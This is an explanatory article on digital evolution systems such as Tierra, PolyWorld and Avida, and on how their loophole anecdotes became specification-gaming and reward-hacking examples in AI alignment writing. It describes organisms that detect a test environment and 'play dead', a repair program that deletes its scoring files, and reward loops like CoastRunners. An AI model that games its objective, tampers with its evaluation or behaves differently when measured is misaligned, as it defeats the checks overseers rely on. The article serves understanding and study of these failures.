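# Artificial life, digital evolution and the loophole stories used in AI alignment

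## What are digital organisms, and how did Tierra, PolyWorld and Avida work?

Artificial life (ALife) is the study of life-like processes by building them in software, robots or chemistry. The computer scientist Christopher Langton named the field in 1986 and organised its first conference the following year at Los Alamos, New Mexico. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) traces earlier work to John von Neumann, whose design for a self-reproducing machine on a grid of simple cells was published in 1966, and to Langton's much simpler self-reproducing loops of 1984. Both men aimed to engineer a single replicator rather than let a population of them evolve.

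Digital evolution is the copying, mutation and selection of genomes inside a computer. A digital organism is a program or simulated creature that reproduces, mutates and competes there. Researchers who run these systems have often got results they neither wanted nor foresaw. They shared these stories by word of mouth for years, until *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 of them in print. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have used many of the stories as examples of optimisation exploiting a badly stated goal.

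Whether a loophole story supports the lesson drawn from it depends on what happened inside the program. Tierra, PolyWorld and Avida, three systems from the early 1990s, produced surprises that sound alike when summarized in one line but had quite different causes.

### Selection with a score and without one

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, held that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness. It therefore does not need DNA. A computer can easily provide replication and variation by copying a block of memory and making random changes to the copy. Differential fitness means that some variants leave more copies than others, and the experimenter has to decide how that difference arises.

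An experimenter can select digital organisms with a fitness function, an automatic score that decides which candidates reproduce. To evolve a walking robot, for example, they might score each controller by how far the robot gets before it falls, then breed from the highest scorers. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, and it is the usual method in engineering. In open-ended selection, the experimenter sets no score, and the organisms compete for something scarce, such as processor time or memory. Those that survive and copy themselves spread. Researchers mostly use this method to study evolution.

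A fitness function specifies what the experimenter wants, but a candidate can score well on it without doing what the experimenter intended. Alignment researchers call this specification gaming. Open-ended selection has no such specification, so surprising results come from how the experimenter built the world. Many systems, including PolyWorld and Avida, mix the two methods.

In most simulations of the time, the simulator copied the genomes and applied the criteria of selection. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra, argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that such artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection, because the organisms were not free to find their own ways of succeeding. He also acknowledged a drawback to this freedom, quoting Peter Cariani, a theorist of emergence, who warned that devices which evolve their own criteria would not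 be useful for human purposes because those criteria might well diverge from ours.

### Tierra: parasites from a single flipped bit

The organisms in Tierra, which Ray first ran in 1990, are short programs in a machine language he designed. Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code, so Ray limited his language to 32 instructions and left out numeric addresses.

Tierra's programs occupy an area of memory called the "soup", which holds 60,000 instructions. A scheduler gives each program a short turn on the processor. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and those that generate errors move up faster. Each program can write only to its own block of memory and to a second block that it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and execute code anywhere. Copying is deliberately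 unreliable, with about one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Other bits flip at random across the soup, and instructions occasionally misfire.

Most of what followed came from how Tierran programs jump to patterns of instructions instead of the numbered locations that normal programs use. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when run and serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. If a jump instruction is followed by 0001, the system searches outward in both directions, beyond the program's own boundaries if necessary, for the nearest complementary pattern, 1110, and continues execution from there. Ray took the idea from molecules, which bind where their surfaces fit.

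Ray began each run with a single program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, 48 of which were markers of this kind. The ancestor finds the patterns at its beginning (1111) and end (1110), subtracts their addresses to get its length, and reserves a block of memory of that length. Then it calls its copying procedure, which sits behind the pattern 1100 and copies the program one instruction at a time. Finally it divides, and the daughter gets its own processor. The first replication takes 839 executed instructions. About 375 such programs fill the soup.

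Suppose one bit flips in instruction 42, in the middle of the marker for the copying procedure. The pattern 1100 becomes 1110, which is also the pattern for "end". The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 and copies only its first 45 instructions into its daughter. The daughter has no copying procedure, so it cannot reproduce alone. But when it searches for the pattern 1100 and a full-length program lies within the search range, generally 200 to 400 instructions, its processor jumps to that program's copying procedure and runs it. The processor's registers still hold the daughter's own address and length, so the procedure copies the daughter. Ray called such programs parasites, and they typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

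The parasite does not damage its host directly, but it competes with the host in the soup and has barely half as much code to copy, which is an advantage where selection favours small programs. The parasites could not take over, because once hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying procedure within range. Their calls failed, and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered. Ray found that the two populations rose and fell in the cycles described by the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard model of predators and prey.

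Over longer runs, programs of 79 instructions appeared that resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon died out. Lehman and colleagues attribute such escapes from parasites to patterns that no longer match. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite could live alongside the resistant programs, but fourteen other variants of the same length could not invade.

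Hyper-parasites went further by taking over the parasites' processors. Ray describes one with 80 instructions, 19 of which differ from the ancestor's. When a parasite calls the hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure does not return control. It jumps to the hyper-parasite's reproduction loop and then measures the hyper-parasite again, overwriting the address and length in the parasite's registers. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Parasites went extinct in these communities. The next programs to appear had 61 instructions and could copy themselves only when they lay next to others of their kind. Later, 27-instruction programs sat between two such neighbours and captured the processor as it passed between them.

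According to Lehman and colleagues, Ray expected to tinker for perhaps years before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies emerged the first time Tierra ran without crashing. "I had no idea that Tierra would get all these different types," he told the University of Delaware magazine Messenger in 1992. By then, the smallest program had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor.

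None of this is specification gaming. Ray wanted diversity and got it, and he had specified no outcome that the parasites could fail to deliver. The parasites depended on his decision to let programs execute each other's memory but not write to it. He made that decision knowingly, and he notes in his paper that the operating system and instruction set together determine which relationships between organisms are possible, including that of parasite and host.

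### PolyWorld: the indolent cannibals

PolyWorld, created by Larry Yaeger, then at Apple Computer, simulates animals instead of bare code. Its fullest description is Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994). Simple polygonal creatures move about a flat plain where food grows. A creature's genes set its size, strength, top speed, lifespan and the layout of its neural network. The network takes in a single row of coloured pixels (what the creature would see from where it stands), its current energy level and a random number. It controls seven behaviours: eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, narrowing or widening the field of view, and lighting up the front of the body. The network's connections also change during the creature's life by Hebbian learning, which strengthens the link between two neurons when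 both are active. If two creatures overlap and both express the mating behaviour strongly enough, they produce a child with a mutated mixture of their genes.

PolyWorld has a fitness function, but uses it only to get a population established. At the start of a run, most creatures are bad at surviving and reproducing. When their number falls too low, the system can create new ones at random or breed them from the highest-scoring creatures so far. Creatures score points for eating, mating, moving, living out a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once they sustain their own numbers by mating, the score no longer matters and selection depends only on survival.

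Everything a creature does costs energy. In each time step it spends

energy = strength × (sum over behaviours of activation × cost + cost of neurons and connections + fixed drain).

A creature regains energy by eating. Each creature has two energy stores, one for health and one for its value as food. An attack drains only the health store. When health reaches zero, the creature dies and becomes a piece of food worth whatever is left in the other store, so a creature killed in a fight can still provide a lot of energy to whatever eats it.

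In early versions of PolyWorld, parents gave up no energy when they produced a child, but the child started with a good supply, so every birth added energy to the world. Yaeger's annotated recordings, *Polyworld Movies*, describe populations that stayed where they were, mated with each other, fought and killed each other, and ate the dead. Children had become an excellent source of energy. Yaeger called these creatures the indolent cannibals. For a while he got no other kind of population, and he began to worry.

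To fix this, Yaeger made each parent give the child a genetically controlled share of its remaining energy, so the child started life with the sum of the two contributions. In the 1994 paper, he reports that the behaviour then appeared only occasionally, near the corners of the world, where creatures with poor steering tended to collect. His account in the later notes to the recordings is slightly different. There he says he still saw clusters and drifting swarms, but never again the static cannibal colonies.

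A further experiment by Yaeger complicated the free-energy explanation. He removed the food that dead creatures left behind, so creatures gained nothing by eating their relatives, but the same sedentary colonies still emerged. He concluded that the main benefit of staying put had been the ready supply of mates. In *PolyWorld*, the text of a 1993 talk, he therefore calls the word "cannibal" somewhat of a misnomer.

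The two findings are probably compatible. If parents lose no energy when they give birth, a creature that never leaves its mates can multiply without limit, whether or not anyone eats the offspring. Once births use up energy, a crowd of idle parents runs down its reserves. But a retelling in which the creatures bred children in order to eat them gives at best half of Yaeger's account. The start-up score had little to do with the flaw, which also lay in reproduction rules that made energy freely available when Yaeger had meant it to be scarce.

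### Avida: the organisms that played dead

Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and C. Titus Brown started Avida in 1993. As in Tierra, the organisms are programs that copy themselves, and a run usually begins with a hand-written ancestor, often about 50 instructions long, that can only reproduce. Unlike Tierra, Avida gives an organism extra processor time if it reads in numbers and outputs the result of certain logic operations on them, so it runs faster and copies itself sooner. The hardest standard task is to determine whether two 32-bit numbers are equal. In a well-known experiment by Richard Lenski and his colleagues, this ability evolved in about half of the populations, in programs that needed between 17 and 43 instructions for it.

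Avida therefore falls between the two kinds of selection. The experimenter decides which tasks earn processor time but does not choose parents by score, and an organism that solves every task but fails to copy itself leaves no offspring. Carl Zimmer reported in Discover (2005) that Adami used rewards of processor time to evolve organisms that could add numbers, and that within six months this worked every time, although some of the evolved methods looked completely insane to him.

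The best-known Avida story comes from Ofria's study of how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks, which speeds up replication, from the benefit of robustness, meaning that a random change to the program does little harm. To study robustness alone, he had to stop replication rates from improving. According to Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, the system paused each time a mutation occurred, placed the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population.

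Replication rates stayed flat for a while, as expected, but then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the main environment supplied random ones, so the inputs indicated where a program was running. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. Ofria called this "playing dead". They passed the test because a program that does not replicate is no faster than its parent. Back in the population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than before.

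The programs needed no cunning, although the phrase suggests it. Ofria's filter removed every mutant whose improvement showed up in the test, so the only improved mutants left to multiply were those whose improvement didn't show up there. A program could be one of these just by responding to a few specific numbers, so in effect Ofria was breeding programs for that response.

He first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment, so that a fixed set of numbers no longer distinguished the test. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms that now spread used the random inputs to perform the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that does a task half the time has a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and so of passing. It can then do the task in the main population and benefit from it. Since the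 test ran only when a new mutation occurred, one lucky pass was enough for the organism and all its unmutated descendants.

Simple arithmetic shows why performing the task only some of the time helped an organism. An organism that performs the task with probability p passes the test with probability 1 − p, and afterwards it collects the reward a fraction p of the time. On this rough measure its advantage is p(1 − p), which is zero if it always or never performs the task and greatest when p is one half. Matching the test to the real environment had removed the signal that distinguished them, but the test was still a single, brief sample of behaviour with consequences that lasted much longer.

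The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Organisms could no longer survive by replicating slowly only during a separate measurement, so a low reading now meant that an organism really was leaving few offspring.

Of the three surprises, this one comes closest to specification gaming. Ofria wanted no organism to replicate faster than its parent, but organisms could pass his test for this and still replicate faster.

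The 2018 account of this story is first-hand, but it is an anecdote and gives no count of runs or organisms. Zimmer's article *Testing Darwin* had already carried a short version in 2005. In that version the organisms under test stop processing numbers, while in the 2018 account they stop replicating. Writers often cite a 2001 *Nature* article, which Ofria co-wrote, for the story. According to its abstract, the experiment used forty pairs of populations, with one of each pair under a fourfold higher mutation rate, and showed that slower but more robust organisms can beat faster ones as mutation rates rise. The abstract mentions neither the isolated test nor organisms that stop replicating in it, so it supports the setting of the story, but the reader has to rely on Ofria's recollection for the story itself.

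Researchers still work in this tradition, and some no longer supply an ancestor program. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) started from random 32-byte programs with no built-in copying and produced programs that both copied themselves and solved arithmetic tasks. When programs were also penalised for each step they spent on the arithmetic test, a minority of runs produced programs that halted early whenever a certain register was not zero. That register was nonzero for fifteen of the sixteen possible test inputs, but always zero at the start of an encounter with another program.

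## What did the 2018 collection gather, and how do its loopholes work?

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic organised the collection by asking for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution. They received 90 submissions, chose the best and made everyone behind a chosen submission a co-author, so the stories come first-hand. Ofria, Ray and Karl Sims are among the authors. The first version, from March 2018, had 27 anecdotes. Later versions, including the one published in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020, have 32.

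Most of these results had never been published, which Lehman and colleagues attribute to publishing habits. Many scientists think a researcher's surprise is too subjective to report. The surprising result was often irrelevant to the question under study or got in the way of answering it. Papers also tend to present only the final, successful experiments, and reviewers often punish authors who do otherwise. A researcher who found that creatures were exploiting a bug would therefore fix it, rerun the experiment and publish the new results.

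The collection has four categories, two of which cover loopholes. Under "misspecified fitness functions", candidates score well without doing what the experimenter wanted. Under "unintended debugging", they exploit faults that the experimenter did not know about. The other two categories hold solutions that were better than the experimenter expected and results that resemble biology. Ofria's organisms that played dead are under misspecified fitness functions, and Ray's parasites are among the results that resemble biology.

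The two categories roughly correspond to loopholes in the measure and loopholes in its implementation. Correcting the program so that it calculates what its designer thought it was calculating removes a loophole in the implementation, but not one in the measure.

### Loopholes in the measure

In the early 1990s, Sims evolved creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. Each genome described the body and the neural network that drove the joints. In a typical run he kept the best fifth of 300 creatures and bred from them. To evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over.

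Consider a rigid pole of height h standing on end. Its centre is h/2 above its foot. If the foot stays in place while the pole tips over, the centre ends up about h/2 to one side. Over ten seconds its average speed is

(h/2) ÷ 10 = h/20 per second.

A pole 10 metres tall therefore scores half a metre per second without using a joint, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. The dimensions of each block are numbers in the genome, so a small mutation can make a creature slightly taller and its score slightly higher. Walking needs several coordinated joints, and a creature with only half of that coordination may not move forward at all. Selection could favour taller creatures from the start, well before any could walk. Some of Sims's creatures also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

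Sims fixed this by letting each creature collapse before he measured it, so that it had no height left to exploit. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Without friction, nothing pushes a falling pole sideways, so its foot slides out and its centre drops straight down.

Peter Krcah repaired a score of this kind and then saw his creatures exploit the repaired version. He was evolving similar creatures to jump, and at first he scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had been lowest at the start, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored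 almost ten times as high as the earlier jumpers. When he watched them, he saw that they did not jump. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air.

Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If the program recalculates which part is lowest at each moment, a somersault doesn't raise the score, because the head is now near the ground. Krcah's program identified the lowest block at the start and tracked only that block, so it measured how far one block rose, when he wanted to measure how far the whole creature did.

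Software tests can have the same weakness. GenProg, which Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest and their colleagues introduced in 2009, repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and scoring each variant by how many tests it passes. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describes an early target, a web server with a security hole in the code that handles POST requests (which browsers use to send data). The team had supplied five tests of normal behaviour, and GenProg fixed the hole by removing POST altogether. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

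MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. A full test would also check that the output contains the same items as the input. In another project, the researchers limited programs' processor time to stop infinite loops. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost no processor time.

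In the best-known GenProg story, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many programs suddenly got perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing. Weimer describes it more briefly, as a repair that deleted the trusted output and printed nothing.

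In the longer version, the deletion gave the program no advantage over its rivals, because every other program got full marks too. The trick took one destructive mutation rather than generations of selection, because the programs could write to the files that held the answers. The story is therefore weak evidence that selection favours tampering with a score, but good evidence that candidates shouldn't have access to the files used to score them.

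Weimer advises checking whether each test could be passed by an empty program, one that loops forever, or one that always crashes. With GenProg, a program that crashed every time had also counted as a success because of a mix-up over how two pieces of test software passed on error codes.

A loophole can also come from a test that is too easy, even when the scoring is correct. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could do well by doing the opposite of what it had done last. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

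### Loopholes in the implementation

Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way his program calculated motion. The first version advanced in small time steps using Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and force stay constant during each step. The resulting error is small for slow movements, but it gives fast ones energy that didn't come from the creature's muscles.

A weight swinging back and forth on a spring shows how quickly this grows. If the weight swings at angular frequency ω and each step lasts Δt, the simple form of Euler's method multiplies its energy by

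1 + (ωΔt)²

at every step, when the true factor is 1. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight that swings once a second gains about 0.4% per step, and one that swings five times a second gains about 10%. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the fault worked in the same direction: those that rapidly twitched small body parts shot through the water at impossible speeds. The system he described in 1994 uses a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the length of the step. He warned then that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak in.

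Nick Cheney and his colleagues later had a similar problem with soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. In some populations, the creatures evolved to have only a few cells, and the steps became so long that a creature's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made the creature vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

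Robert Feldt evolved aircraft-braking controllers that exploited a fault in arithmetic. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998) describes the system they controlled, which stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the controller decides how hard to brake the two drums attached to the cable. It must stop aircraft of 4,000 to 25,000 kg arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second, without overloading the brakes, the airframe or the pilot. Lehman and colleagues, who set the story on an aircraft carrier, report that Feldt expected this to take many generations but got almost perfect scores almost immediately.

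The cause was overflow. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of space, and a number too big for that space can wrap round to zero, as a car's odometer does. Some controllers braked hard enough to destroy the aircraft, and the calculated force wrapped round to zero. The program therefore recorded no force on the aircraft and gave them a perfect score for gentleness. Feldt warns in the 1998 paper that the environment used to evaluate the programs must be free from errors, because every program depends on it.

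In 1997, students in a class that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by exploiting a flaw in its opponents. It could express its moves over a huge range of coordinates, and it opened with a move extremely far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

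The most closely documented case is from the Atari game Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks on eight Atari games with a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the program made 798 randomly altered copies of the current network, played a game with each, and combined the 50 that scored best into the next network. One resulting Q\*bert player completed the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million points before time ran out, but the game did not move on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain the bug.

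The network could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games that differed only in their starting conditions, and it averaged about 263,000 points. Eight scores of nearly a million would account for almost all of that average. Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points. Retellings that mention only the million-point score leave out the first network's low-scoring games and the two weaker networks.

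Another Q\*bert player stopped trying to finish the level and repeatedly jumped off the edge when an enemy was next to it. The enemy followed and died, and the player collected the points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player loses a life by jumping but gets enough points to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write in the collection that the game doesn't count the lost life because of a bug. In the first account, the game follows its rules and the fault is in using points to measure good play, while in the second, the fault is in the game's code.

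### Surprises that were valid

Some equally strange results gave the experimenters what they wanted. Antoine Cully and his colleagues were preparing a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage. They used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which looks for the best solution of each type instead of a single best one. They classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and the algorithm searched for the fastest gait of each type. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

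The simulated robot did move without using its feet, as a robot with damaged feet might need to. The only odd thing is that the simulated robot starts on its feet. The team left the first few tenths of a second out of the score because they wanted to measure the steady gait rather than the start.

Adrian Thompson's circuit is less clear-cut. In the 1990s he evolved the connections on a reconfigurable chip so that it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations the circuit did this perfectly. He then disabled the parts of the chip that were not connected to the main circuit. This should have made no difference, but performance got worse. The circuit apparently relied on subtle electromagnetic effects between components. It also depended on the quirks of that chip and on the temperature of the laboratory.

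Thompson tested his candidate circuits on a real chip, so there was no simulator to exploit. Lehman and colleagues count the resulting circuit as a legitimate solution, and it was one for a single chip in a single room. A manufacturer who wanted to put the design on thousands of chips would have called the same circuit, with the same score, a failure.

### Two hard cases for the definition

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment as well as the reward, so the definition also covers Sims's swimmers and Feldt's aircraft, where the designer had wrongly assumed that the simulator was sound. Krcah's somersaulting creatures fit the definition, but the elbow-walking robot does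 not, because its designers got the outcome they had asked for. Krakovna and colleagues admit that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable, and that they have no objective way to distinguish the two.

The case of a robot arm with a disabled gripper falls somewhere in the middle. Researchers had used MAP-Elites to find ways for the arm to move a small box to as many places as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. The algorithm instead found ways of striking the box that forced the fingers open, and the fingers then closed firmly around it. This let the arm carry the box to many positions.

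If the researchers wanted the box moved to many different places, the arm did what they intended and exploited no loophole. But if they wanted to learn what an arm can do without grasping, the result defeated the purpose of the experiment. Lehman and colleagues take the second view and say that the result undermined the experimenters' intent.

They set it beside a 1996 experiment in which David Moriarty and Miikkulainen evolved networks to move a simulated arm to a target. Evolution took five times as long as before, and a bug turned out to have disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached the target by whipping its elbow round so that inertia turned the whole robot. Both arms worked around a disabled part, but nobody had meant to disable the second arm's motor, so its solution defeated no one's intention and is hard to call gaming. Whether such behaviour counts as gaming depends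 entirely on what the experimenters wanted, which an observer could not work out from the movements or the scores.

The PolyWorld cannibals, which are not in the collection, raise a different difficulty because Yaeger's established populations had no score to satisfy. The cannibals exploited a flaw much like the one that Sims's swimmers exploited, since energy appeared from nowhere in both worlds. But Sims had set an objective, speed through the water, and the swimmers scored highly on it without swimming properly. Yaeger had assumed that energy would be scarce in PolyWorld, but he had not set this as a goal for the populations.

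It is more accurate to call the cannibals a consequence of a badly designed environment than an example of specification gaming. One could count survival and reproduction as the objective, and Yaeger's energy rules as part of the specification in the broad sense. But every organism that persists under open-ended selection meets that objective, so the term would then apply to any population whose way of life its designer disliked.

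## How did these stories become standard examples in AI alignment?

Before writers on AI alignment took up digital evolution, they used another cautionary tale, which is probably untrue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told it in August 2008. In his version, the US Army wanted a neural network that could detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that he had seen several versions of the story and had never found the original source.

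### The search for the tanks

The writer Gwern Branwen tried to find that source, because a documented case would have been useful to alignment researchers. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he collects about two dozen versions, which differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network learns to detect the weather, the time of day or differences in film development. Writers who give a source usually cite Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told the story in a 1992 article and called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book that year without calling it a legend.

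The tank story most likely began with a question at a conference. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that the story came from him. He said that about fifty years earlier, at a talk on a network that detected tanks, he had suggested that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks the speaker was describing work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who published a paper on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in 1964. Their team's preliminary studies used a processing step that removed absolute brightness, so Fredkin's guess may well have been wrong. Kanal recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which prevented the team from publishing its results. Branwen's reconstruction is partly conjecture, but nobody has produced a first-hand account of the failure the story describes.

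Branwen advises against telling the story even as a parable, because it gives no idea how common the problem is and suggests that AI systems fail in obvious and amusing ways. He also thinks it draws attention to biased data, which he considers a lesser danger than rewarding a system for the wrong thing. Researchers can correct a biased set of photographs by collecting better ones, but no amount of data corrects a bad reward, and a more capable system will pursue that reward more effectively. He therefore lists documented cases of bad objectives for people to use instead, several of them from digital evolution.

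### The evolved radio

One case on Branwen's list was already well known in alignment writing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. Paul Layzell connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches and let an evolutionary algorithm set the switches. He wanted the circuit to oscillate at 25,000 cycles per second without the capacitors that normally control the timing.

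Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, and when Layzell rewarded only oscillation in preliminary experiments, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. Each circuit's score was

a + k × (lowest frequency ÷ highest frequency) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

where a is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency and k is a constant. The second part is greatest when the frequency is steady and exactly on target. A circuit with a frequency of 60 cycles per second or less scored only a. The equipment took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

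Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored well even though their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They seem to have amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The reward for noise favoured amplifiers from the start, and the signals they picked up were steady enough during the brief measurement to score well. The test had the same weakness as Ofria's in Avida, because a circuit only had to behave well during the measurement.

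Bird and Layzell were interested in how organisms acquire new senses, and they did not present the radio as a failure. They argued that it was only the second device to have gained a sensor by a process like natural evolution, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They also argued that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the environment a simulated circuit can detect.

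Alignment writers took the same feature as a warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide readership, alludes to the radio, as How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes in its own retelling. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), a technical report that MIRI (2015) released on 29 January, uses the example in an argument.

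Nate Soares argues there that a machine maximising a formal goal will tend to push anything the goal leaves out to an extreme. Suppose the goal is to have as many happy-looking human figures as possible, with no mention of their size or moral worth. The machine can score highest by making vast numbers of tiny mechanical dolls. If its designers forbid dolls, it will use the closest alternative they have not forbidden, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of human brains. Designers cannot list every such alternative, because they do not know what they have overlooked. He cites the radio as evidence that even a simple search can use features of the world that nobody had considered.

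It does support that point, but Soares also states that the same algorithm would have produced a self-contained oscillator if it had run on an abstract model of the board. Bird and Layzell report no such run. They did simulate the circuits that had oscillated on the real board, but the simulated copies did not oscillate. Those successful circuits are arguably better evidence for Soares than the radio. They had met the target, and nobody had rewarded them for noise alone, yet some of them stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

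The same report uses the tank story, citing the Dreyfus article, to warn that training examples can leave out something important. Soares calls the story a "classic parable", so he isn't necessarily claiming that it happened.

A reader later asked why MIRI's publications cited Bird and Layzell so often. Soares replied that theirs was the first example that came to mind, and that he had written all the pieces in which it appeared. He suggested Adrian Thompson's work on evolved circuits and Yaeger's PolyWorld as other examples. So the radio was prominent at MIRI largely because one author habitually used it. Machine-learning researchers also encountered it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and their colleagues used it to introduce reward hacking.

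Even careful writers have misreported the radio. Bird and Layzell's measurements show that the radio circuits never oscillated stably, so they did not do what the humans intended. Branwen writes that they did, and therefore asks whether the radio belongs on his list.

### The boat race

In December 2016 Amodei and Jack Clark described a comparable result from reinforcement learning in the OpenAI post *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. They had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for finishing it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

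Reinforcement learning had older stories of this kind. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. On a circle of radius r, with the goal outside it, the cyclist gets 2r closer in one half of each lap and 2r further away in the other. It earns a reward for 2r of progress on every lap, even though it finishes each lap where it started. An equal penalty for moving away would have brought the total for each lap to zero.

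Randløv and Alstrøm had added the reward for progress to make learning easier, just as Layzell had rewarded noise to get evolution started. Designers often reward partial progress because a learner may never reach the real goal by chance, but the learner can then collect that reward indefinitely. The problem in the boat race had a similar cause, except that the game's makers had chosen the points. It was also easy to explain, because the objective was an ordinary game score and anyone could watch the boat on video.

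### How the 2018 collection adopted the language of alignment

Lehman and his colleagues already connected their collection with AI safety in its first version, released in March 2018. They wrote that the examples in a category then called "selection gone wild" were relevant to the "nascent field" of AI safety, where researchers worried about reward functions that only appeared sensible. To explain why such examples mattered, they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Superintelligence*, both of which had borrowed the story of the evolved radio from evolutionary computing.

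A later version, from 2019, makes the connection more explicit. Lehman and colleagues renamed the category from "selection gone wild" to "misspecified fitness functions", added the terms "reward hacking" and "AI alignment", and cited work by MIRI and by Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. The new name is more accurate because selection worked normally in these stories and the experimenter had chosen the wrong score, whereas the old name suggests a process out of control. The new name also made the comparison with reinforcement learning easier, since fitness functions and reward functions serve much the same purpose.

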